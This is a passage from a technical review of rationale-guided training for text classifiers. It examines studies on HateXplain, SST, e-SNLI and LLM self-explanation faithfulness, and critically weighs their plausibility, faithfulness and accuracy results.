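Resck and colleagues repeated the experiment with three classifiers on HateXplain, film reviews and tweets. AUPRC rose in all nine cases, by 0.4 to 7.0 points. The largest gain came from a simple classifier based on word counts, on HateXplain, but its accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Accuracy rose slightly along with AUPRC in five of the nine cases, including all three on tweets. Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off between plausibility and accuracy is unavoidable once the architecture is fixed, but in their results it was clear only on HateXplain.

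These gains are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers picked the models by hand after seeing their results on the test data, and the best of many models usually looks a little better than it is. They also trained only the final layer of the language models during this search, so guidance could change how the classifier used its vectors but not the vectors themselves.

In another test, the researchers compared their loss with the attention guidance of Mathew and colleagues, again using LIME. The model trained with their loss reached an AUPRC of 73.0% and an accuracy of 66.5%, while the model with guided attention reached 72.0% and 67.5%. The two approaches differed by only about one point on each measure.

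Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is a proper goal. Resck and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that pursuing it is an ethical problem, because an explanation may convince users of a decision without reflecting how the model made it. Resck and colleagues respond that their loss never adjusts the explanation method, so explanations can become more plausible only if the classifier's behaviour changes. This response is stronger for their loss than for attention guidance, which directly adjusts the scores that users see. It still depends on LIME being reasonably faithful, which they acknowledge is an assumption.

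### High scores that say little about guidance

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* reports some of the highest agreement with human rationales in this literature. Annotators assigned moral categories to 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments and highlighted the words that justified each category. The researchers trained BERTimbau to detect hate speech while guiding its final-layer attention toward those words. Token F1 rose from 0.846 to 0.896, IoU F1 from 0.761 to 0.836 and AUPRC from 0.831 to 0.927.

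They also compare these scores with SRA's 0.745 on the same comments and conclude that moral rationales give better alignment with human explanations. But the two studies score explanations against different highlights. Unguided BERTimbau already scores 0.846 on the moral highlights, about 0.10 more than the guided SRA model scores on the hate speech highlights. The moral highlights must therefore be much easier to match under this scoring, and most of the difference between the studies does not come from guidance.

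mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, learned almost nothing about hate speech, yet its attention matched the moral highlights very well. It classified only 53% of the comments correctly without guidance and 54% with it, when guessing would get about half right. Its token F1 was 0.883 without guidance and 0.895 with it. One possible reason for the close match is that the comments are short and the highlights cover much of each one, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

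The guidance in this experiment may also have been very weak. The researchers report an attention weight of 0.001, while SRA uses a weight of 10 for the same kind of loss. If the explanation loss was multiplied by 0.001, it would have had almost no influence on training, and the gain of 0.05 could partly reflect ordinary differences between training runs.

A second result in the paper can't be right as printed. When BERTimbau predicted the moral categories, guidance reportedly raised token F1 from 0.725 to 0.966, but IoU F1 after guidance was only 0.240. By the paper's formulas, this IoU F1 means that 24% of the comments had a token F1 above two-thirds. The average token F1 could then be at most about 0.75, which would require those comments to score 1 and the rest to score two-thirds. The two scores can't come from the same explanations, so the gain of 0.241 can't be used as evidence.

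Qureshi and colleagues trained guided classifiers on HateXplain and on BullySent, a set of about 6,400 social media posts that mix Hindi and English. Each classifier's loss guided one of four attribution methods, and they scored the classifier with that same method. The token F1 scores below use whichever selection rule gave the higher score.

| Guided attribution | HateXplain | BullySent |
|---|---|---|
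| Attention | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.22 | 0.45 |

They conclude that guidance improves plausibility, but they give no plausibility scores for the unguided classifiers. Without those scores, the results show how the guided methods rank but not whether guidance improved any of them. On HateXplain, guided LIME did worse than highlighting every word would, and guided Input×Gradient did no better.

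The ranking also changes with the dataset. Attention had the best score on HateXplain but less than half of LIME's score on BullySent. Qureshi and colleagues chose the guidance weight by how well the classifier predicted labels, which gave 5 for HateXplain and 0.05 for BullySent. They suggest that irregular spelling and switching between languages make BullySent's highlights harder to match, but the guidance may instead have been too weak to shape the attention.

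### Does the target have to come from people?

An explanation loss could make attention more plausible just by concentrating it on fewer words. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tested this by training recurrent networks with three different losses:

- **Sparsity:** The loss penalises attention that is spread over many words. It uses no information about which words are relevant.
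- **Heuristic:** The loss pulls attention toward a target made by simple rules that favour nouns, verbs and adjectives. For hate speech and restaurant reviews, these words get more weight if annotators often highlight them.
- **Human highlights:** The loss rewards overlap with the rationale mask for each text.

The datasets were HateXplain, the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and a set of restaurant reviews. Sparsity and human highlights improved AUPRC on all three. The heuristic had little effect on HateXplain, but on the restaurant reviews it sometimes did better than human highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that words of praise or complaint are enough to explain a restaurant review, while the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

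Given the sparsity result, researchers cannot credit all of a gain in plausibility to what the annotators highlighted, because some of it may come from making attention more selective. But too much sparsity is harmful. For one pair of e-SNLI sentences, a guidance weight of 0.06 left attention on only one word in each sentence, "with" in the first and "rug" in the second. At that weight, the classifier's F1 score on e-SNLI fell from 0.815 to about 0.793.

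The heuristic has a different limit, because attention that copies it can't match the annotators better than the heuristic does. As the heuristic's weight increased, AUPRC approached the heuristic's own score, which was 0.655 on the restaurant reviews and 0.522 on HateXplain. The heuristic is also not fully independent of human highlights, because it uses them to decide how much weight each word gets.

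The number of recurrent layers affected plausibility more than any of the three losses did. When Nguyen and colleagues placed three or five recurrent layers below the attention layer instead of one, classification improved but plausibility fell. The extra layers mix information across positions, which makes the vectors at those positions harder to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that attention in deep networks such as BERT can give plausible explanations, and report that early experiments found no promising layer or head. SRA can train a single BERT head to match the highlights closely, although that head has less control over the prediction than the only attention layer of a recurrent network.

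### What human judges prefer

Overlap scores penalize any difference from the annotators' highlights, even though other words may justify the label equally well. Strout and colleagues avoided this problem by using human judges, who preferred the guided classifier's highlighted sentences about twice as often as the unguided classifier's. Both classifiers were convolutional networks, an older kind of network that detects short patterns of words.

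Judges saw 166 reviews that both classifiers had labelled correctly, and a result counted only when at least two reliable judges agreed. To check that the unguided classifier's explanations were not simply poor, the researchers also compared them with three random sentences. Judges preferred the explanations for 57% of the reviews and the random sentences for 16%, so guidance improved on explanations that people already found useful.

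The two classifiers often chose different evidence. They selected no sentences in common for about a third of the reviews, and ranked the same sentence as most important for only 19%. In the examples Strout and colleagues print, the unguided classifier tends to pick sentences about the plot, while the guided one picks sentences that give the reviewer's opinion. This is a meaningful improvement for a reader who wants to see why a review counts as positive. But the researchers used the best of several training runs for each classifier, so the result may not hold for a typical run.

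On reviews that both classifiers labelled wrongly, the guided classifier tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unguided one highlighted more sentences that supported the correct label. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that more plausible explanations might make errors harder to notice, because someone checking the guided classifier's mistakes would see evidence that makes the wrong label look right.

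## Does the guided classifier rely more on the highlighted words?

If guidance makes a classifier rely more on the highlighted words, attribution methods not used for the guidance should also score those words higher. If only the guided attribution changes, the classifier has probably lowered the explanation loss without changing which words it relies on. Earlier work on attention showed that training can change attention weights while a classifier keeps using the same words. Ferreira and colleagues (COLING 2025) tested whether this also happens under rationale guidance.

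### Six attribution methods for one classifier

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that accepts long texts, on 6,920 sentences from SST. They trained some classifiers without guidance and others with an explanation loss on one of three explanations: top-layer attention (averaged over heads), attention rollout or Input×Gradient. They trained each classifier with 15 random seeds. Based on classification loss, they chose a guidance weight of 1.0 for all three kinds of guidance.

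They then scored every classifier with six methods. Three were the methods they had used for guidance. For a classifier trained with attention guidance, for example, rollout is a non-guided method. The other three were ALTI and two versions of DecompX, which are too slow to use in training. ALTI uses the attention part of each layer and combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX also covers the feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. One version stops at the final vector of the CLS token, and the other continues through the classification head to the score for the label.

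The table shows how well each method ranked the highlighted words above the others on SST validation sentences. The scores are AUC on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. "Joint" means the usual sum of two losses. The constrained rows come from a second experiment described below.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input×Gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
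| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 (guided) | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 (guided) | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, Input×Gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 (guided) | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 (guided) | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 (guided) | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
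| Constrained, Input×Gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 (guided) | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

### What ordinary training changes

Guiding top-layer attention raised its AUC from 35.6 to 78.6, but the AUCs of Rollout, Input×Gradient and both versions of DecompX changed by less than half a point. These four methods give no sign that the classifier had learned to use the annotators' evidence, although attention alone would suggest that it had.

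ALTI is the exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. This rise is too large to be chance over 15 runs, but it may not reflect greater reliance on the highlighted words. ALTI scores are computed partly from attention weights, so a change in top-layer attention can affect them directly. When Ferreira and colleagues trained networks on the attention loss alone, with no sentiment labels, ALTI reached 78.2 while DecompX with the head fell to 52.0. ALTI can therefore rise sharply even when DecompX scores show almost no preference for the highlighted words.

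Attributions could change without changing their agreement with the mask, and AUC would miss this. The researchers therefore used Kendall's rank correlation to compare how guided and unguided classifiers ranked the words in each text. Two unguided classifiers with different seeds also rank words somewhat differently, which gives a baseline. After attention guidance, only the attention rankings differed clearly more than this baseline. When the researchers scored each layer separately, attention had become more plausible only in the top layer.

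Guiding rollout or Input×Gradient had little effect even on the guided scores, which rose from 27.9 to 28.7 for rollout and from 50.7 to 53.8 for Input×Gradient. These classifiers never came close to satisfying the global explanation loss, so the two experiments can't show what happens when a classifier does satisfy it.

### How a classifier can satisfy a local loss

Ferreira and colleagues argue that a classifier trained with attention guidance can still use unhighlighted words in its lower layers. The film review classifier that copies "but" into other positions could do this and still have an explanation loss of zero. The loss is zero if the CLS token gives a quarter of its top-layer attention to each word in "the romance was enchanting", whatever information those positions contain.

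An explanation loss computed on attention rollout would not be zero. Suppose the network has two layers. In the first, each of the four highlighted words gives 80% of its attention to "but" and the rest to itself, while the CLS token attends only to itself. Rollout then gives "but" a score of 0.20 and each highlighted word 0.075, and leaves the other 0.50 on CLS. Training could lower this loss by making the first layer stop copying "but" into the other positions.

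The gradients of the two losses differ in the same way. Top-layer attention depends on the lower layers only through the vectors they pass upward. Training can therefore reduce the attention loss by adjusting those vectors to produce the right queries and keys, whatever else they contain. Rollout at each layer also includes the rollout from the layer below, so the rollout loss has an additional term for each layer's attention pattern.

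This account fits the scores well, but Ferreira and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of results. They did not find a particular shortcut and trace it through the lower layers.

### Forcing the explanation loss down

The researchers estimated how low each explanation loss could go by training networks on that loss alone. The rollout loss fell to 0.032, compared with 0.064 in joint training. The gap was smaller for attention, which reached 0.030 alone and 0.040 in joint training. When they raised the guidance weight as high as 100, the explanation loss approached its minimum, but the classification loss rose, more for rollout than for attention. This trade-off counts against the idea that learning the rationale helps the classifier learn the task.

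The researchers then replaced the sum of losses with a constrained objective:

minimise L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

Here θ stands for the network's weights and b is a limit near the lowest explanation loss that the network can reach. For rollout, b was 0.030 in training. The method, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the fixed guidance weight with one that grows during training while the explanation loss is above b and shrinks while it is below. A developer who uses joint training chooses how heavily to penalize a mismatch, whereas the constraint sets how much mismatch is acceptable, even if enforcing it lowers accuracy.

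With the constraint, attention guidance raised attention's AUC further, to 87.6, while the AUC for DecompX with the head fell from 58.5 to 57.6. The classifier's attention can therefore match the annotators' highlights almost as well as the loss allows without the classifier relying more on the highlighted words, as far as DecompX can measure.

Constrained rollout guidance, by contrast, raised all six scores. DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3 without the head and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it. DecompX differs enough from the guided method for these gains to support the conclusion that the classifier's output depended more on the highlighted words. ALTI's rise to 87.9 is weaker evidence because ALTI combines layers in much the same way as the guided method.

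Ferreira and colleagues conclude that both forms of constrained global guidance affect every attribution method. The evidence for Input×Gradient is weaker. DecompX with the head rose by less than three points, and training was unstable. Only about one seed in three produced a network that kept both losses low, so the researchers trained extra networks until they had 15.

A smaller change also appeared in a different kind of text. The researchers prepared highlights for 50 business reviews from Yelp, partly by correcting a language model's suggestions. Constrained rollout guidance raised DecompX with the head from 59.5 to 65.5 on these reviews. The researchers could not run DecompX on the long film reviews in Movies.

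A network can rely more on the right words without using them well. The networks trained on the rollout loss alone scored 77.1 on DecompX with the head, about the same as the constrained classifiers. These networks were trained without sentiment labels, so they couldn't learn which words were positive.

### The effect on accuracy

The next table gives the same classifiers' macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. SST is the in-domain test set, and the other four are out-of-domain. The Amazon reviews come from the site's film and television section. The average is the author's own calculation.

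| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon | Out-of-domain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 | 90.9 |
| Joint, Input×Gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 | 89.8 |
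| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, Input×Gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

Joint attention guidance gave the best out-of-domain average, although measurements with DecompX showed no increase in reliance on the highlighted words. Part of the gain came from avoiding bad runs. On Movies, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that guidance makes training less likely to produce a classifier that generalises poorly. The gains are small relative to the variation across seeds. The 2.1-point difference on Movies is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance, while the 0.7-point difference on Yelp is about 2.4 standard errors (author's calculations).

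The classifier that relied most on the highlighted words did worse than the unguided one on all five datasets. Constrained rollout guidance cut F1 on SST from 94.4 to 91.1 and lowered the out-of-domain average by two points. The drops on Yelp, IMDb and Amazon are much larger than the variation between seeds, but the drop on Movies is not.

Constrained rollout lowered scores by 3.3 points on SST but by only 1.5 to 2.5 on the other datasets. This difference is more favourable to guidance than the rest of these results, since it would be expected if the classifier had stopped using some patterns that work only in the SST sentences. But the classifier had evidently stopped using useful evidence too, and Input×Gradient guidance led to larger losses out of domain than on SST.

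The constraint is also severe. With a limit close to the minimum, the classifier has little room to use relevant words that nobody highlighted, such as "thin". A looser limit on a global loss might increase reliance on the highlighted words with fewer drawbacks. Ferreira and colleagues leave open how much reliance would be desirable.

They also looked for a link between plausibility and out-of-domain F1 among classifiers trained in the same way but with different random seeds. If reliance on the highlighted words improved robustness, the classifiers that relied on them more should do better on new texts. They found no clear correlation, whether they measured plausibility on SST or on the out-of-domain reviews, so a developer could not have used plausibility to pick the most robust classifier.

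### Limits of the experiment

All these results come from one task and one pretrained network. Ferreira and colleagues think it unlikely that other tasks would behave differently, but non-guided methods did improve in Rehman and colleagues' English hate speech results, which gives some reason for doubt. Sentiment may also leave less room for improvement, since an ordinary classifier already labels about 94% of the SST test sentences correctly. Another limitation is that the SST masks are rule-based.

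AUC is also poor at detecting reliance on a single shortcut. If an attribution method ranks the unhighlighted word "but" first and all the highlighted words next, AUC falls by only 1/m of its maximum, where m is the number of unhighlighted tokens. For an SST sentence with 12 unhighlighted tokens, AUC would still be 92. The measure is better at detecting broad shifts between highlighted and unhighlighted words.

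A more direct test is to delete or replace the highlighted words and compare the effect on guided and unguided classifiers. Ghaeini and colleagues did this with simulated rationales and found that guided classifiers relied modestly more on the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues used deletion only to check how faithful their attribution methods were on the unguided classifier.

### Are SRA's explanations more faithful?

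Eilertsen and colleagues write in their abstract that SRA produces explanations that are "more faithful and human-aligned". They measure faithfulness with comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). The table shows their HateXplain results alongside scores they reprint from earlier work.

| Classifier | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unguided | Attention | 0.447 | 0.057 |
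| BERT, unguided | LIME | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, guided by Mathew and colleagues | Attention | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, guided by Mathew and colleagues | LIME | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT with masked rationale prediction | Attention | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| SRA | One guided head | 0.417 | −0.013 |

SRA has the lowest comprehensiveness in the table and the best sufficiency. The words it selects are enough for a confident prediction, but deleting them lowers its confidence slightly less than deleting the words unguided BERT attends to lowers BERT's. Eilertsen and colleagues interpret the low comprehensiveness as a sign that the classifier uses the wider context as well as the selected words. That is plausible, but it would also mean the explanation leaves out some of what the classifier uses.

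On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454, while LIME and SHAP scored between 0.57 and 0.95 on four unguided classifiers. On BERTimbau, the network SRA also uses, LIME scored 0.91 and SHAP 0.85. SRA again had the best sufficiency, at −0.036 against 0.002 to 0.024. The claim of greater faithfulness therefore holds for sufficiency but not for comprehensiveness, where SRA does worse than most of its competitors.

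The obvious comparison is between the same head with and without guidance. The supplement reports plausibility, accuracy and fairness for a guidance weight of zero, but not comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so these results don't show whether guidance made the head more or less faithful.

These results are not directly comparable with earlier work. On HateXplain, the unguided SRA head matched the annotators' highlights far less closely than the unguided BERT attention in the table, so the two studies must have extracted or selected attention differently. SRA's short selections may also lower its comprehensiveness score.

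On HateBRXplain, the scores for LIME and SHAP come from a 10% sample of the offensive comments. If SRA's average includes harmless comments, that alone would lower it, because deleting a word from a harmless comment usually doesn't make it look offensive. SRA's comprehensiveness also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.114.

The two classifiers of Mathew and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they come from one study. With guidance, comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.424 for attention but rose from 0.436 to 0.500 for LIME. Attention's sufficiency worsened from 0.057 to 0.160. The guided classifier depended more on the words that LIME selected, but attention became less accurate at showing which words the classifier used. LIME's selections also agreed slightly less with the annotators' than they did without guidance, so there is no sign that the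 classifier switched to the highlighted words.

### Training for faithfulness as well

Supporters of rationale training can reply that the loss should reward faithfulness as well as plausibility. UNIREX, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds terms for faithfulness. It trains a classifier together with an extractor, which scores each token and selects the highest-scoring ones as the explanation. The extractor can be a separate network or share most of its layers with the classifier.

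Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, developed this approach further. Their classifier processes each text in three forms: the full text, the selected words alone, and the text without the selected words. Two differences in classification loss measure faithfulness:

d_suff = L(selected words) − L(full text)

d_comp = L(full text) − L(text without selected words)

Training lowers both d_suff and d_comp. A low d_suff means that the selected words are enough for the classifier to predict the label, and a strongly negative d_comp means that it predicts much less well without them. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the selected words alone and 0.40 on the rest. The losses are 0.105, 0.163 and 0.916, so d_suff is 0.06 and d_comp is −0.81. A margin limits how far training can push each difference below zero. Without one, training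 could keep lowering the total by making the classifier's predictions worse on texts with missing words.

A third term trains the extractor to select the words that annotators highlighted. Choosing the top-scoring words is an all-or-nothing step with no useful slope, so the method estimates a gradient by slightly changing the scores and comparing the selections. This lets errors in classification also adjust the extractor. (In UNIREX, by contrast, the link between the two parts depends on whether they share layers.)

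These faithfulness terms act on the classifier's predictions, much as Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 constraint did. If the extractor selects the words that annotators highlighted, the classifier can't satisfy the terms by rearranging attention in one layer, because its output has to change when those words are removed.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compared the methods on sentence pairs from e-SNLI. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 across those methods.

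| Method | Trained for | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average, including accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, shared layers | Both | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| REFER | Plausibility | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| REFER | Faithfulness | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| REFER | Both | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

When REFER was trained only for faithfulness, it scored 0.92 on faithfulness but 0.36 on plausibility. It selected words that its classifier depended on, but people had mostly highlighted other words. When it was trained for both, plausibility rose to 0.99 and faithfulness fell only to 0.88, so in this task a classifier can learn to depend on words much like the ones people chose. On a second dataset, the common-sense questions of CoS-E, the two goals conflicted slightly.

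With the added terms, comprehensiveness on e-SNLI rose from 0.243 to 0.329, sufficiency (where lower is better) fell from 0.205 to 0.059, and token F1 rose from 0.254 to 0.792. The starting token F1 is easy to beat, since highlighting every word would score about 0.41. The improvements in faithfulness carried over to two other datasets of sentence pairs. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.212 to 0.310 on MNLI, which covers more varied writing, and from 0.272 to 0.320 on HANS, whose sentences mislead classifiers that rely on word overlap.

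But the training objective includes measures closely related to the ones the researchers report. Training guided comprehensiveness directly, just as it guided attention in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. The classifier was trained throughout on texts with missing words, and it may have learned to lower its confidence when words are missing in a certain way. Attribution methods outside the objective, or tests that replace words instead of deleting them, would give independent evidence.

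The classifier also became no more accurate. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.3% on e-SNLI, from 74.7% to 74.1% on MNLI and from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS. It rose only on a set of 50 hand-annotated sentence pairs, from 76% to 78%, a difference of one pair.

When the REFER classifier predicted the wrong label, the extractor's selections still matched the annotators' fairly well, with a token F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for correct predictions. Sufficiency was much worse, at 0.157 compared with 0.049 (lower is better), so the selected words alone supported the wrong predictions less. A user who saw only the highlights would have little warning of this weaker support.

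### Fitting the explanation to the classifier

Another approach is to train the classifier's explanations to describe the evidence it already uses, without changing that evidence. After this training, the film review classifier that relies on "but" should name "but" in its explanation. Two recent studies try this with large language models that label a text and explain the label in words. They take the training targets from tests of the model's own behaviour, not from annotators.

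Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used two sizes of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2. They replaced each word in a text in turn with a redaction marker and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to name the word with the largest effect when asked for the most important word. In two other styles of explanation, the model redacts that word or rewrites the text so that the label would change.

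An explanation counts as faithful if the corresponding edit changes the model's answer. For the larger model on tweets, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14% to 26% when the model named a word, from 11% to 20% when it redacted one, and from 30% to 60% when it rewrote the text. Across both models, three tasks and three styles, the share rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on correct labels instead usually made explanations little more faithful, or less so.

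Shares of 20% or 26% are better than they sound, because many predictions don't depend on any single word. Even the words that Doi and colleagues had selected by testing changed the larger model's answer only 30% of the time, and the trained model did quite well against that limit.

The training also caused some large drops in accuracy, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. When they trained the smaller model to name words, its accuracy on news topics fell from 75% to 53%, and the larger model's fell from 82% to 60%. A model that has become less certain may change its answer more easily after any edit, which would raise the faithfulness score even if its explanations were no better. Comparing the effect of editing the named word with that of editing a random one would help show whether a higher score came from better explanations or from lower certainty.

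Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report" may change the model's answer about Jordan's motive from helping to taking credit. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an inserted word that changed the answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The inserted word changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model couldn't do well by always or never mentioning it.

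The researchers measure faithfulness as the correlation between whether a word influences the model and whether the model mentions it. For randomly inserted words, this correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for Qwen3, both with about 8 billion parameters. If a model mentions the word half the time, a correlation of 0.536 means that influence and mention agree in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

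Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. These models became good at detecting influence but still did not mention influential words in their ordinary explanations. The researchers also tested a second kind of insertion, a hint about which answer the user prefers. They report the same two scores there, 0.664 and 0.607, for both the yes/no training and reinforcement learning, so one pair may be a copying error.

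The researchers used the original models to calculate which words were influential and did not update these labels as training changed the models' answers. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions shifting toward the old labels. The skill also transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama's correlation for user hints was only 0.178, and Qwen3 showed no comparable transfer.

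## Does guidance improve accuracy and resistance to shortcuts?

Several studies report that guided classifiers label texts more accurately than unguided ones, especially texts unlike their training data. This gain is evidence of better reasoning only if it comes from the words that annotators highlighted, because an added loss term can change accuracy no matter what it targets.

### Natural language inference

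Stacey and colleagues obtained the most reliable positive results. Their task, natural language inference, is to judge how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). Many hypotheses in SNLI, a standard dataset, contain wording that reveals the label, so a classifier can often be right without using the premise. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs on which this shortcut fails.

The researchers trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, which adds human explanations to SNLI. The attention target combined the words annotators highlighted with the content words from the annotators' written explanations. The table shows average percent accuracy over 25 random seeds.

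| Test set | Unguided | Guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The first four gains remain significant after correcting for tests on several datasets, but the gain on HANS does not. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult set, both versions did no better than guessing.

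Guidance removed between 3% and 4% of BERT's errors on every set except ANLI (author's calculations). That looks like a small general improvement, with little sign of special resistance to the hypothesis shortcut. Stacey and colleagues take the larger accuracy gain on SNLI-hard as a sign that explanations help most with the hardest examples, but BERT makes more errors on the harder sets, so a similar percentage reduction in errors produces a larger gain there.

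The network's attention changed in a way that fits the researchers' account. When they guided all twelve heads of the top layer, the share of attention on the premise rose from 23% to 51% in that layer and from 31% to 54% in the layer below, which the loss did not target directly. The benefit was smaller for DeBERTa, a stronger network, whose accuracy on the SNLI test set rose from 92.59% to 92.69%.

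### Larger gains on unfamiliar texts

Joshi and colleagues report much larger gains. They trained BigBird on SST or e-SNLI, with 18 combinations of attribution method and explanation loss, and tested it on other datasets. On the long film reviews in Movies, accuracy rose from 89.8% without guidance to 96.7% with attention guidance and a KL divergence loss. On MNLI, the best version of Input×Gradient guidance raised macro F1 from 46.2 to 55.3. Guiding a learned extractor from UNIREX worked less well, and one version cut accuracy on Movies to 74.7%.

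These averages come from only three runs per setting, and the unguided runs varied widely. On Movies their standard deviation was 6.8 points, so one bad run could account for most of the gain. Joshi and colleagues describe many of the gains on unfamiliar datasets as statistically significant. Under the test they name, their printed means and standard deviations support this for some gains on MNLI but for none on Movies, Yelp or Amazon (author's calculations).

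The gains on MNLI also start from a weak baseline. The unguided classifier had a macro F1 of only 76.2 on e-SNLI itself, whereas the unguided BERT of Stacey and colleagues labelled about 90% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. A weaker classifier has more room to benefit from any change in training.

Contrast sets test for shortcuts more directly. Each set contains a test example and versions of it that other researchers had edited by hand to change its meaning, for example by replacing "big dog" with "small dog". A classifier gets credit only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly, so it fails if it relies on a shortcut that survives the edit. On film reviews, the share of sets labelled entirely correctly rose from 73.9% to 81.8% with the best attention loss. On sentence pairs, it rose from 16.8% to 19.3% at best.

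Another experiment raises doubts about how much the individual highlights contributed. Joshi and colleagues replaced them with masks based on two general lists of sentiment words, so nobody had to read the training texts. With Input×Gradient guidance and mean absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with the word lists and 95.5% with individual highlights. On the contrast set, accuracy was 83.5% with the word lists and 81.5% with individual highlights. The word lists did less well on artificial sentences that test specific skills, where only one of the classifiers trained with them beat the unguided one.

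The number of highlights had no consistent effect either. Accuracy on Movies was 92.4% when the researchers gave highlights for a random 5% of the training sentences, 86.2% for 15%, 89.8% for 50% and 95.5% for 100%, compared with 89.8% for no guidance. If the classifier were learning mainly from the content of the highlights, one would expect more highlights to help.

Joshi and colleagues also found that, starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, 30 minutes of highlighting improved accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling new sentences. They conclude that highlighting is the better use of a small budget. By their estimates, though, an annotator can highlight only 16 sentences in 30 minutes and label 615 in 24 hours. Sixteen sentences can't teach a classifier much about which words express sentiment, so the improvement is more likely due to the added loss itself or to chance differences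 between runs.

### Few training examples

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on small samples of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. They used the highlights either for attention guidance with KL divergence or for multitask learning, in which the same network also learns to predict which words the annotators highlighted. The table shows accuracy in percent.

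| Training method | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Attention guidance | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

A classifier trained with attention guidance on 600 reviews did slightly better than one trained on 1,200 reviews with labels alone. This saves substantial effort if highlighting a review takes less time than finding and labelling another. The gain from guidance shrank from 6.0 to 2.9 points as the training set grew, as one would expect if the classifier gradually learns from labels what it would have learned from the highlights.

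The same pattern would appear if guidance only limited overfitting, because overfitting is worst with few examples. A network overfits when it memorises its training texts instead of learning patterns that work on new ones. Multitask learning makes this explanation more plausible, because it used the same highlights and gained at most 1.4 points. Attention guidance may pass on the information in the highlights better, but its advantage could also come from how its loss affects training.

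### Why compare with random targets?

An explanation loss trains the network on which words annotators considered relevant, and it also adds a second objective that competes with fitting the labels. Comparing guided and unguided classifiers measures the combined effect. To separate the two effects, researchers can train a third classifier with the same loss and the same number of target words, but with the words chosen at random. Any improvement of this classifier over the unguided one must come from the added objective. Only the further improvement with human highlights is evidence that their content matters.

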